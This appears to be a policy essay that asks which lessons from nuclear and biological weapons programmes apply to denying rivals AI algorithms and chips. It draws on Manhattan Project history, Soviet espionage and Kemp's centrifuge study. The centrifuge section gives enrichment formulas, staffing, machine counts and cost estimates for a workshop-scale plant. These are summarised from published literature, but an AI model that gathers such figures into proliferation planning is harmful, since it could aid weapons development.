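# Denying rivals know-how: which lessons from weapons programmes apply to AI algorithms and chips

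## What know-how denial and hardware denial mean, and when a historical lesson carries over

Since the Second World War, governments that hold a dangerous technology have tried to slow rivals seeking it, mostly in two ways. They keep knowledge secret by classifying documents, holding back papers and limiting who may work with whom, and they withhold the materials and machines that a weapons project needs. Governments now face the same choice over artificial intelligence (AI). The United States already restricts sales to China of the chips used to build and run AI models, and researchers have begun to work out what it would take to guard the ideas behind those models as well. Does a government slow a rival more by guarding ideas or by withholding equipment, and can the history of weapons programmes answer that question for AI?

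American policy on export controls is unsettled. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note from the research firm Rhodium Group, describes two camps. One wants tighter controls while the United States still leads in computing power. The other expects tighter controls to push China into making its own chips sooner, and would rather keep it dependent on American ones. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. On that view, the question is how long each kind of denial delays a rival.

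### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Know-how is the knowledge of how to make something work, and it usually includes both explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down, copy and send, such as the quantities, oven temperature and baking time in a bread recipe. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by practice and pass on mainly by working together. For example, apprentices learn how dough feels when it is ready for the oven by working beside a baker and spoiling some loaves.

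*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) takes the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995). Their "tacit" covers both knowledge that nobody has put into words and knowledge that perhaps nobody can, and the difference matters for secrecy. Carrigan gives the example of Iranian technicians who wrecked centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, because they assembled them with bare hands and traces of sweat unbalanced the rotors. The technicians needed to wear gloves, which is easy to explain once somebody knows it. Some of what passes for tacit knowledge in a laboratory may be of this sort, and a rival could get it from one talkative employee. Acquiring a skill that can't be put into words, such as a baker's feel for dough, would take a long time working alongside someone who has it.

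### The two kinds of denial

Know-how denial means keeping knowledge from a rival through secrecy, classification, or limits on people and publication. Hardware denial means keeping from a rival the materials, machines or chips that a project needs. Export controls, which require a licence to send goods, software or knowledge to certain places or people, can serve either purpose.

Controls on explicit knowledge, hardware and tacit knowledge fail in different ways. Explicit knowledge is easy to copy, and the owner may not notice a theft because they still have the original. One breach is enough to lose the secret for good. Smuggling a thousand chips past customs gives the buyer only those chips, and getting more means running the same risk again. Tacit knowledge moves slowly, with the people who have it, though they can train others once they arrive. Many projects need all three. A factory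 with the right chipmaking machines, for example, still needs staff who can get working chips out of them.

### How developers make and run an AI model

Researchers begin work on a new model by training many small ones to compare designs, data and settings, and they keep what works. In the main training run that follows, thousands of chips feed the model text and other data, measure how far its predictions miss, and gradually adjust its weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. Developers count the computation this takes in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and work through problems. The result is a file of weights, which can reach terabytes for the largest models.

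Using the trained model takes chips too. Running one copy needs far less computing power, or compute, than training did, but a company with millions of customers, or a government that wants thousands of copies working on a problem, needs a great deal. A model therefore requires compute during the experiments, during the training run and for as long as anyone uses it.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) names compute, data and algorithms as the three main inputs to AI capability. Know-how denial in AI mainly means keeping rivals from getting algorithmic insights, which are ideas about model design, training or operation that give more capability from the same compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that these insights are often compact and easy to pass on, and that they exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads at the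 same time.

Model weights don't fit neatly under either know-how denial or hardware denial. They are information, so a thief can copy them, but they are also the product of the compute used to train the model. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without knowing how to make it.

### Effective compute

A simple formula puts ideas and equipment on one scale:

E = C × A

C is physical compute, A is the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, and E is effective compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) made early use of effective compute to combine hardware and algorithmic gains on a single graph. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with a quarter of the operations, A rises fourfold, and E rises as much as if the developer had bought four times as many chips.

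Suppose a leading country has 100 units of compute and algorithms four times as efficient as its rival's, and the rival has 25 units.

| Situation | Leader's E | Rival's E | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 × 4 = 400 | 25 × 1 = 25 | 16 times |
| Rival obtains every idea | 100 × 4 = 400 | 25 × 4 = 100 | 4 times |
| Rival obtains equal compute | 100 × 4 = 400 | 100 × 1 = 100 | 4 times |

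The sixteenfold lead is a fourfold lead in compute multiplied by a fourfold lead in ideas. Hardware denial protects the lead in compute, and know-how denial protects the lead in ideas. They are worth the same here only because the example sets both leads at four. In practice, their relative value depends on how large each lead is and how quickly it shrinks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms roughly tripled effective compute each year between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival whose ideas are six months old is behind by a factor of about 1.7, and one whose ideas are a year old is behind by a factor of three.

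The formula is an accounting device that leaves out a few details. Efficiency is always relative to a chosen level of performance, so A changes with the measure of performance used. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives the example of a model with four times the effective compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, as measured by the model's prediction error on test data.

C and A also depend on each other. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it reconstructs (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute, and under its own extrapolation assumptions) to two changes whose benefit grows with scale. These are the move to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If that is right, a stolen idea is less useful to a thief with few chips. A shortage of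 chips can also slow the growth of A, because researchers find and check new ideas by running experiments. Hardware denial may therefore have wider effects than the table suggests.

### How to test an analogy

A historical lesson carries over to AI only if AI shares the conditions that produced it. Testing this means stating the finding narrowly, naming the conditions behind it, and checking whether each holds for AI.

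*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) draws on nuclear historians for the finding that information about weapon design was often not enough for a state to get the bomb. This finding depended on three facts about nuclear weapons, so it does not show that leaks matter little in general. The builder still needed fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium), which was scarce. Turning a design into a device took skills that the documents did not contain. And a stolen design was only a description of a weapon and could not itself be detonated.

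The condition about a scarce input seems likely to hold for AI, because developers need chips for training. The condition about skill seems doubtful for a rival like China, whose developers already build strong models and could use a leaked idea immediately. The last condition fails for weights, because a thief who copies them has the model itself. The nuclear finding therefore gives some support to withholding chips, but it is little help in judging how much a skilled rival would gain from leaked ideas, and it is misleading about weights.

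A lesson's relevance also depends on whether the goal is to keep rivals below a fixed threshold or to preserve a moving lead. A fixed threshold is a capability that stays the same while the means to reach it get cheaper. The first atomic bomb was one, and a state that reached it ten years late still had the bomb. A moving lead lasts only while its holder keeps improving faster than the rest. Governments have both goals in AI. They fear models that could help someone make a pathogen, and they want to stay ahead.

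Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, show why denial works differently against a fixed capability threshold than against a moving lead. They write performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where an investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) operations and algorithms turn those operations into performance. As both functions improve over time, developers with small budgets reach capabilities that used to be beyond them (the "access effect"), while the best-funded developers go further than before (the "performance effect"). Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, likewise starts from the observation that the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall once a developer has shown it at the frontier, meaning in the most capable models of the time. Denial therefore only delays a rival from reaching a fixed threshold, but it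 could preserve a moving lead for as long as the handicap lasts.

Three proposed differences between AI and the weapons programmes bear on whether to deny rivals know-how or hardware. All three are factual claims that evidence could contradict.

- **Open publication.** AI researchers publish many of their ideas, so a government may have little left to hide. This depends on whether the unpublished part is the part that matters.
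- **Porous companies.** Commercial firms build the leading models, and their staff change jobs, talk to friends and speak at conferences. Secrets may therefore escape faster than they did from weapons laboratories. But Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, so the laboratories set no very high standard.
- **A continuing need for compute.** A state with enough fissile material for a bomb can build it and keep it. An AI developer needs chips for the next experiment, the next training run and every answer, so a cut in supply could hurt even a rival that has caught up. How much it hurts depends on whether the rival can make its own chips, and on how far better algorithms can stretch the ones it has.

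Open publication and companies that leak information would weaken know-how denial. A continuing need for compute would strengthen hardware denial. One of these conditions could hold while another does not.

### What researchers have done with the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover the early years of a transformative technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The similarities they cite are broad: both technologies have civilian and military uses, came out of scientific breakthroughs, and could do harm on a global scale. The differences are more specific and more relevant to denial: software is intangible and hard to inspect, AI develops quickly, and private companies lead its development, whereas states controlled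 nuclear work from early on.

Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can still be useful despite these differences, because authors use it for purposes that don't require a close likeness. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, look for mistakes to avoid, and cite the bold proposals of the 1940s to get bold proposals considered now. This is a fair defence of the analogy as an aid to thinking, but Hatz accepts that copying a policy would require the domains to be much more alike. Because she included only works that engage with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations for AI, the 43 works cannot show how often researchers looked at the nuclear record and found nothing to apply.

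The works differ on secrecy. Grace (2015) studied the physicist Leó Szilárd, who urged his colleagues to keep fission research quiet before anyone had built a bomb, and judged his success limited or ambiguous at best. Ord (2022) argued that even with security on the level of Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's bomb laboratory, key AI ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) warned that secrecy damages deliberation and trust. These arguments draw on many of the same events of the 1930s and 1940s, and Zaidi and Dafoe themselves note the problem with reasoning from a single case. Controlling physical inputs looks more promising in the literature, and several of the proposals focus on chips because software is so hard to monitor.

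### Chips as fissile material

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the strongest case that the comparison with weapons programmes holds for hardware. They want states to treat advanced AI chips the way they treat enriched uranium. Both require a difficult industrial process that few can manage. More fissile material can give a bigger explosion, and more compute gives a more capable model. To support the claim about compute, they cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute behind a model and its benchmark scores. They also cite scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with added compute, which have held across fifteen orders of magnitude. Because chips are physical objects, officials can license each sale, count the chips in a data centre and return to check them. Makers can also build in firmware that reports a chip's location and shuts it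 down in the wrong country, which is impossible with uranium.

Hendrycks and colleagues are much more pessimistic about keeping secrets. They argue that security tight enough to stop the most capable states could take years and would drive out foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. They propose protecting weights and research ideas well enough to stop terrorists and ideological insiders, without trying to shut out a superpower.

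This argument for controlling chips, because the ideas will get out anyway, only partly answers the opening question. Their denial policy is aimed mainly at "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. To restrain rival great powers, they rely on the threat of sabotage. The argument is weaker against China, which can try to build its own chip industry, than against a terrorist group, which cannot. The correlation between compute and capability across models also doesn't show how far a well-staffed rival could make up for less compute with better algorithms.

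Sastry and colleagues find the nuclear analogy encouraging but inexact. Chips process data, so a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, and a data centre is like an enrichment plant. The history of centrifuge controls is therefore more relevant than that of uranium controls, because a state can learn to build centrifuges, whereas it either has uranium ore or must buy it. Chip controls have the advantage of a more concentrated supply chain. Sastry and colleagues report between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the states that coordinate nuclear export controls, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. However, chips give off no radiation for a border guard to detect, and the public release of weights, which lets people with moderate skills use a model without paying to train it, has no obvious nuclear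 counterpart.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses the same comparison to argue for an international agreement on chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more cautious, because any such scheme depends on advanced chipmaking being concentrated. As of 2023, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominated production of the most advanced processors, and only Samsung and Intel also made them. China is spending heavily to end its dependence on foreign chipmakers.

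Jensen Huang, then head of the chip designer Nvidia, attacked the same weak point in April 2026, when the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel put the uranium comparison to him. Huang called it a lousy analogy, saying "it's a chip that they can make themselves". He also said that most advances in AI had come from algorithms. Huang had a commercial interest, since Nvidia wanted to sell to China, but his objection still deserves an answer. If China can make chips that are good enough, hardware denial fails. If algorithms drive most progress, ideas deserve more protection than they now get. Patel replied that Chinese firms still buy Nvidia's chips and that their founders complain of too little compute, and Huang agreed that Nvidia's chips are better. The remaining questions are how far Chinese chips fall short and how much of the shortfall better algorithms can make up.

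## Case histories of nuclear and biological weapons programmes

Jensen Huang argued against chip controls on the grounds that China can learn to make the chips it cannot buy. Several states learned to make atomic bombs without being able to buy them, and historians and sociologists have worked out in some detail what each state started with, what it lacked and how long it took.

A nuclear programme has to make fissile material and then build a bomb around it. Studies of bomb-building mostly find that a state with stolen documents still has years of work to do. The main study of uranium enrichment finds that nearly any state can now enrich uranium without foreign help. The two tasks require different skills, and ordinary industry now has the skills needed for enrichment.

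### From a design to a working bomb

In a 1995 article, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked whether people could ever uninvent nuclear weapons. MacKenzie reprinted the article almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996). If written knowledge is enough to build a bomb, nobody can uninvent it, because libraries already hold too much of that knowledge. But if building one also takes practised skill, that skill will die out once people stop using it, and a later generation would have to work most of it out again even if it had the old drawings. A state that steals the drawings is in much the same position, because it also lacks the practice.

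A gun-type nuclear bomb fires one piece of fissile material into another, so that together they are big enough to sustain a chain reaction. An implosion bomb surrounds a ball of plutonium or uranium with explosives that must squeeze it evenly from all sides at once.

MacKenzie and Spinardi begin with Los Alamos, where in April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave new arrivals five lectures that already contained the idea of the bomb. Some physicists expected the rest to be easy. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because he thought the only hard part was making plutonium. The first staffing plan was for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, partly because it had also taken on purifying plutonium.

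Most of the extra work was engineering. No existing military gun was fast and light enough, so the laboratory designed its own. In the spring of 1944, its scientists found that plutonium from reactors gave off stray neutrons that would set off a gun-type bomb too early. They abandoned the plutonium gun and had to make implosion work. Implosion required explosive charges cast in exact shapes without cracks or bubbles, detonators that fired at the same time, and crucibles that could hold molten plutonium.

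Some of this knowledge was explicit rather than tacit. For example, anyone could have passed on the fact about stray neutrons in one sentence. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that some of what the physicists lacked may have been explicit knowledge that metallurgists and engineers already had, but they think, based on the historical record, that this is not the full explanation.

They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s, designers simulated explosions with computer programs of up to a million lines, but still thought a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the measured energy. A new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and the country had between fifty and seventy good ones. One man tried to write a classified textbook of weapon design and gave up. The factories also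 depended on skill. In one bonding process, workers watched for the moment when the metal surface turned shiny and then slightly hazy, and no instrument could detect it as well as they could.

This testimony needs some discounting because many people in the laboratories opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and the claim that only testing and long experience make a good designer supported their position. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that neither the minority who favoured a ban nor the computer specialists, who had the most reason to trust the programs, denied the role of skill. But nearly all the interviewees had worked on compact, efficient weapons with little margin for error, so a country that wants one crude bomb may not need their judgement.

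An American experiment of the 1960s gives that doubt some support. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes three newcomers to weapons work who produced a bomb design in three years of part-time work. A weapons designer at the Livermore laboratory eventually told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Nobody built the bomb, so the experiment did not test casting the explosives or machining the core, which had given Los Alamos so much trouble.

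### How later programmes fared

If documents were enough, countries that came later should have been quicker. MacKenzie and Spinardi date the first five programmes as follows.

| Programme | Start | First test | Worked with people who had built a bomb | Set out to copy an earlier bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Yes | Yes |
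| France | 1955 | 1960 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | No | No |

Britain had the best start, because more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They later helped compile a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the Americans' work. They could list the bomb's parts and explain how it worked, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. Their explosive charges shrank unevenly in the moulds, and they filled the gaps with PVC tape. They changed the core twice because of worries about safety in the air. In 1944 planners expected the research establishment for both reactors and weapons to have fewer than 400 people. By 1952 it had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons. Missing know-how did not cause all of the delay, since Britain also had less money for fissile material and other departments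 would not release skilled staff.

The second American weapons laboratory, Livermore, opened in 1952 with full access to the papers of Los Alamos. Its first two bombs fizzled, but they used an unproven material, uranium hydride, so they are poor evidence of how hard it is to copy a proven design. Pakistan is a better case, because American officials said that China gave it the design of a tested bomb. Pakistan still took several years to master implosion. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, cites news reports that China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs, and judges that the gift barely sped up Pakistan's work.

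Iraq is a test of whether a state can make up for missing know-how by buying equipment. From the mid-1970s it acquired furnaces for casting uranium, a press for shaping explosives, high-speed cameras and weapons-related software, mostly from Western companies. By 1991 it had at least five bomb designs but had not built a bomb. Its planned core was so close to setting itself off that one inspector worried about what would happen if it fell off a desk. Israel's bombing of Iraq's reactor in 1981 had forced the programme to use uranium, which was harder, but MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute much of the difficulty to a shortage of skilled people.

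MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that the dates in the table don't show how long designing a bomb would have taken on its own, because every country had to produce its own fissile material at the same time. They decline to estimate that time in months or years. Two other facts count against a strong version of their argument. The first tests outside the United States all seem to have worked, and three of the four countries that followed the Americans from atomic to hydrogen bombs made that step faster than the Americans had.

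Part of the explanation is that the first success reveals that the weapon is feasible, which no government can hide. Before Hiroshima, the German and Soviet governments doubted that a bomb was feasible enough to justify an effort on the American scale. Afterwards everyone knew that it was, and other governments could learn from the American account of the project which materials had worked, so they could concentrate on one route instead of paying for several.

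Dennis seems about right that missing skill is a "show slower" that raises costs and causes early failures but will not stop a state that has money, time and a civilian nuclear industry.

### What Soviet spies supplied

The Soviet Union had no veterans of Los Alamos, but it had excellent documents, some of them public. On 11 August 1945, five days after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, the American government released the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that described enrichment methods but omitted implosion. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and cared a great deal about secrecy, allowed the release because he thought the real secrets were the most technical ones. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay based on the main histories, reports the historian Michael Gordin's view that critics of the release were more right than Groves. Soviet managers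 used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for thousands of newly drafted engineers.

Spies filled many of the gaps. They gave the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material, including plans of the enrichment plant at Oak Ridge and data on a Canadian reactor, along with a tiny sample of uranium-235. Two physicists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, separately supplied the implosion design. The second copy was valuable because the Soviet scientists had to consider that the first might be an American trick, and they had reason to fear execution if their test failed. They were already working on their own design but copied the American one because it was safer.

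Even with the documents, the Soviet project still needed a plutonium industry and people with experience of casting explosives to such fine tolerances. Yuli Khariton, who led the bomb design, asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. In 1948 the project brought in an experienced mechanical engineer because its scientists knew too little about production. Khariton later said that Soviet scientists had to repeat all the calculations and experiments, and that Fuchs's information had not greatly reduced the experimental work. He had an obvious reason to play down the spies' contribution, but the British experience makes his account believable.

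The stolen design also helped the Soviet Union get round a shortage of high-grade uranium ore, whose world supply the United States and Britain had tried to corner. The Soviet Union could use its poorer ore to make plutonium in a reactor, but separating enough uranium-235 from it for a gun-type bomb would have been slower and more expensive. Plutonium doesn't work in a gun-type bomb, so the Soviet Union needed an implosion design, which the stolen plans provided. The leak therefore weakened the control of materials as well as secrecy.

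Historians can only estimate how much time espionage saved, by judging how far Soviet physicists would have got alone and what was holding up the first test. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway concluded that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which implies a saving of two or three years. He thought that the supply of uranium limited the pace more than anything else. The Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design in 1951, which makes his date plausible, although its builders had by then learned a good deal from copying the American one. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* likewise estimates that the delay without spying would have been no more than a few years, and adds that even a slight gain in speed may have mattered in the early Cold War.

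### How a centrifuge works

In 1945 enriching uranium was the part of building a bomb that only a very rich country could do. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Weapons-grade uranium is more than 90% uranium-235. The two isotopes are chemically the same, so engineers have to separate them by weight. They first turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. A molecule of the gas weighs 349 atomic mass units if it contains uranium-235 and 352 if it contains uranium-238.

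The wartime plant at Oak Ridge used gaseous diffusion. Pumps forced the gas through barriers full of microscopic holes, which the lighter molecules pass through slightly more often. At best, one such step multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by

α = √(352 / 349) ≈ 1.0043

A gas centrifuge spins the gas inside an upright cylinder, and the heavier molecules crowd towards the wall. Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb* compares it to a washing machine, except that the cylinder turns about 100 times as fast. The separation between the centre and the wall is

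α = exp(ΔM × v² / 2RT)

where ΔM is the difference in weight (0.003 kilograms per mole), v is the speed of the wall, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. At 300 metres a second and room temperature, α is about 1.056.

Enriching natural uranium to 90% means multiplying the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by roughly 1,250. By these formulas, that takes at least 1,670 successive diffusion steps, or about 130 centrifuge steps. Real centrifuges need fewer because gas circulating up and down the cylinder repeats the separation inside a single machine. Each machine handles very little gas, so a plant needs thousands of them, but they are small and use little power.

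Enriching uranium for a bomb takes a far smaller plant with centrifuges than with diffusion. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compares the two in a passage reproduced in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025). The Oak Ridge diffusion plant employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak, covered 44 acres, and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. In 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

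### Kemp's study of twenty countries

The modern gas centrifuge originated in the Soviet Union, where German and Austrian prisoners helped Soviet scientists perfect it in 1953. When the Soviet Union sent the prisoners home in 1956, they took their knowledge of its principles with them. American intelligence questioned one of them, West Germany hired two, and Dutch designers learned the basics from another at a conference. One of the prisoners, Gernot Zippe, had contributed a reliable bearing, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. The Americans persuaded him to repeat his Soviet work at the University of Virginia, and the American government published his reports between 1958 and 1960.

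It then changed its mind and persuaded the other Western programmes to keep their research secret, but this was too late. New programmes started in Israel, France, China, Australia, Sweden, Italy, India, Japan and Brazil, and almost all of them worked from the published reports.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, used the history of twenty countries to argue that the basic centrifuge is now within reach of nearly every state. His chapter in *Moving Beyond Pretense*, edited by Henry Sokolski and published the same year, gives more detail. Kemp argued that earlier work made smuggling look essential because it covered only recent cases such as Pakistan, Libya and Iran, where smuggling played a large part. He also included older programmes, among them those that never led to a weapon. He drew on declassified American and British government studies, and told MIT News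 that he and his colleagues had interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries.

The centrifuge programmes were surprisingly small. The American and British efforts of 1960 began with engineers who knew almost nothing about centrifuges and had ordinary metalworking tools. Neither had more than 15 technical staff, and each had a design ready for mass production in about 15 months. Australia started with three people, never had more than six, and took almost six years, the longest on record. Programmes with known dates took an average of 25 months, give or take 11.

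Kemp then estimates what a weapons programme would need beyond the prototype. About 5,000 Soviet-type machines produce 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, roughly enough for a simple implosion bomb and half of what a crude gun-type bomb needs. A workshop of 15 to 30 people, making 20 machines a day, could build them all in a year. Britain staffed its first centrifuge assembly line with unskilled workers. In 1959 a German company offered a machine of this type for $235, or about $1,800 in 2012 money. At that price the centrifuges would cost less than $10 million, though buildings, pipes and control systems might cost more.

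Export controls do little to stop countries from building centrifuges. Officials can restrict finished rotors, the centrifuge's spinning cylinders, but most countries could make their own from uncontrolled metal. They can also restrict the electrical drives that run centrifuges at high speed, but the British ran their first centrifuges on hi-fi amplifiers. Governments also cannot count on finding a plant in time to stop it. The Soviet Union opened its first large centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States learned of it 34 years later, when the Russians described it.

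Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the study, reports that 14 countries succeeded with minimal technical and human resources. In LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, the former British diplomat Peter Jenkins counts 13 countries that built enrichment facilities without outside help. Kemp sees organisation as the remaining barrier. Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because their institutions could not run a research project.

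### Objections to Kemp

Pakistan is the obvious counterexample. In 1975 A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist working for a Dutch centrifuge contractor, stole designs and lists of suppliers, which he used to help build Pakistan's programme. He later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. In a 1999 interview cited by exportcontrols.info, Khan said that Pakistan's programme depended mainly on purchases through front companies abroad, which charged commissions of 15 to 25%. Iraq relied heavily on German firms and consultants. According to *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, also from exportcontrols.info, one firm agreed to supply about 50 rotors but could not make them to specification, and Iraq's programme fell behind as a result.

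Kemp thinks the theft probably slowed Pakistan down. Khan had taken drawings of an advanced machine that was very hard to make, and they lacked important manufacturing details. Pakistan had to make so many compromises that its version performed worse than the simple machines other countries developed alone. Khan then passed the same troublesome design to his customers. Of the countries that received help, Kemp thinks only South Africa and Iraq got advice good enough and early enough to matter, and in both cases it came from experienced German engineers.

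This answer is reasonable and fits what happened with bomb designs, where documents without practical experience can lead a buyer into years of trouble. But Kemp cannot show that Pakistan would have succeeded with a simpler machine, because Pakistan never tried to do without its suppliers. His sample also leans towards rich countries with strong engineering. Six Australians took six years, and a team of that size in a country with little industry might take far longer or never finish. A country with a working prototype also still has to build a plant, which needs a supply of uranium gas and thousands of machines that run together without breaking down.

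Kemp argues that controls no longer prevent a determined and reasonably organised state from acquiring the technology, but he does not want to abolish them. According to Jenkins, he accepts that controls force a state to develop the technology itself and to spend time solving problems that an experienced supplier would have solved for it.

### Biological weapons

*Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that written knowledge and money were not enough to make biological weapons. These weapons need no rare material or giant plant, so if knowledge and money were enough for any weapon, they should have been enough for these. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's later book of the same name covers the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes and that of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. For it, she interviewed former American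 and Soviet weapons scientists and searched the archives, and she found that programmes rarely got the results they expected, however much they spent.

Her explanation starts with the fact that microbes are alive and react to small changes in temperature, handling and growing conditions. A procedure that works in one laboratory may fail in another for reasons that nobody recorded because nobody had noticed them. People who have worked with the same organism for years therefore matter more. Organisation also matters more, because those people have to be available when others try to grow the organism in bulk and turn it into a weapon. A *Book review* of her work highlights the same lesson, that a project with several phases should keep them closely connected.

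Secrecy makes it harder for a weapons programme to build know-how. A covert programme has to split its staff into groups that cannot talk freely, and cannot easily ask outsiders for help. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds the same constraints in the small South African programme and in Aum as in the large state programmes. Governments trying to stop a programme may therefore hinder it somewhat just by forcing it to hide.

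Aum, the most striking of her cases, had plenty of money, trained scientists and its own laboratories. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. The bacteria resembled a harmless strain used in animal vaccines, so bad material was at least part of the problem, although an experienced team would probably have known the strain was useless. The Soviet Union did produce working biological weapons, after a huge and lengthy effort. Her cases therefore show expensive and disappointing programmes more often than complete failures. Former weapons scientists, like the bomb designers, also have some interest in saying that their work took rare skill.

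### What carries over, and under what conditions

**Written secrets tend to leak when many people need them.** Two people leaked the Manhattan Project's most important design, and the American government published the centrifuge reports and the Smyth Report. The conditions for these disclosures were a large staff, documents short enough to pass on, and officials who misjudged which facts would help a rival. AI companies seem to meet all three conditions at least as fully, because a useful algorithmic insight may fit in a message.

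**Missing skill slows copying when the recipient is new to the work.** Soviet physicists were first-rate, but they lost time because they had no plutonium industry and little experience with precision explosives. Chinese AI companies that already train strong models have experience in their field, so a government should not count on a delay of years. The weapons cases apply better to a company that has never trained a large model, or to a chipmaker trying to reproduce a factory process from stolen papers. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that strong AI teams could still differ in one kind of skill, the researcher's sense of which problems are worth pursuing, and notes that this would be hard for a spy to steal.

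**Withholding a scarce material delays a rival only while the rival has no other source and no way to do without it.** Uranium supply probably set the pace of the Soviet programme. The delay was limited because the Soviet Union could make plutonium from poor ore and had a stolen design for a plutonium bomb. A rival denied chips could make its own or develop better algorithms. The Soviet case also suggests that a government that controls the hardware still has a reason to guard the ideas that would let a rival do without that hardware.

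**Denying a fixed capability gets harder over time.** A state seeking a bomb needs a centrifuge no better than the one Zippe described in 1960, while machine tools, computers and technical literature have improved every decade since. A fixed AI capability also gets cheaper to reach, so Kemp's pessimism probably applies to attempts to keep a particular dangerous capability from rivals permanently, and much less to attempts to stay ahead of them as the technology advances.

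All four findings come from a few countries, which researchers chose because something notable happened there and people were willing to talk about it. A programme that was abandoned early, or that never began because the equipment was unobtainable, leaves few documents and no former directors to interview. If denial works best by putting states off at the start, these histories will miss most of its successes. They also don't show how much each cause contributed to delay. Britain lacked skill, money and fissile material at the same time, and Iraq lost a reactor to an air raid. There is also no comparable country that had only the documents or only the controls. Statistical studies of nuclear assistance attempt such comparisons across many states, but they have their own difficulties.

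## Statistical studies of nuclear assistance

Political scientists have compared many countries over many years to isolate the effect of foreign help. They test whether countries that received help later sought or got the bomb more often than similar countries without help. The comparison includes countries that failed or never tried, which case histories mostly leave out.

Statistical studies lose detail because a dataset records years of French engineering work at an Israeli reactor as a "yes" in one column.

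### Help with the most sensitive technology

Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) covered 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He counted a country as having received "sensitive nuclear assistance" if a capable supplier state had ever helped it design or build a bomb, given it a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helped it build a plant that could make such material, either by enriching uranium or by extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel (reprocessing). He left out reactors, uranium mining, scientific exchanges and missiles. The outcome was getting the bomb, which he dated to a country's first test or, if it did not test at once, to its first deliverable weapon.

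Twelve countries received such help, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had the bomb by 2000. Six other countries got it without help of this kind. To allow for other differences between countries, Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates the risk that a country still without the bomb gets it at a given time:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

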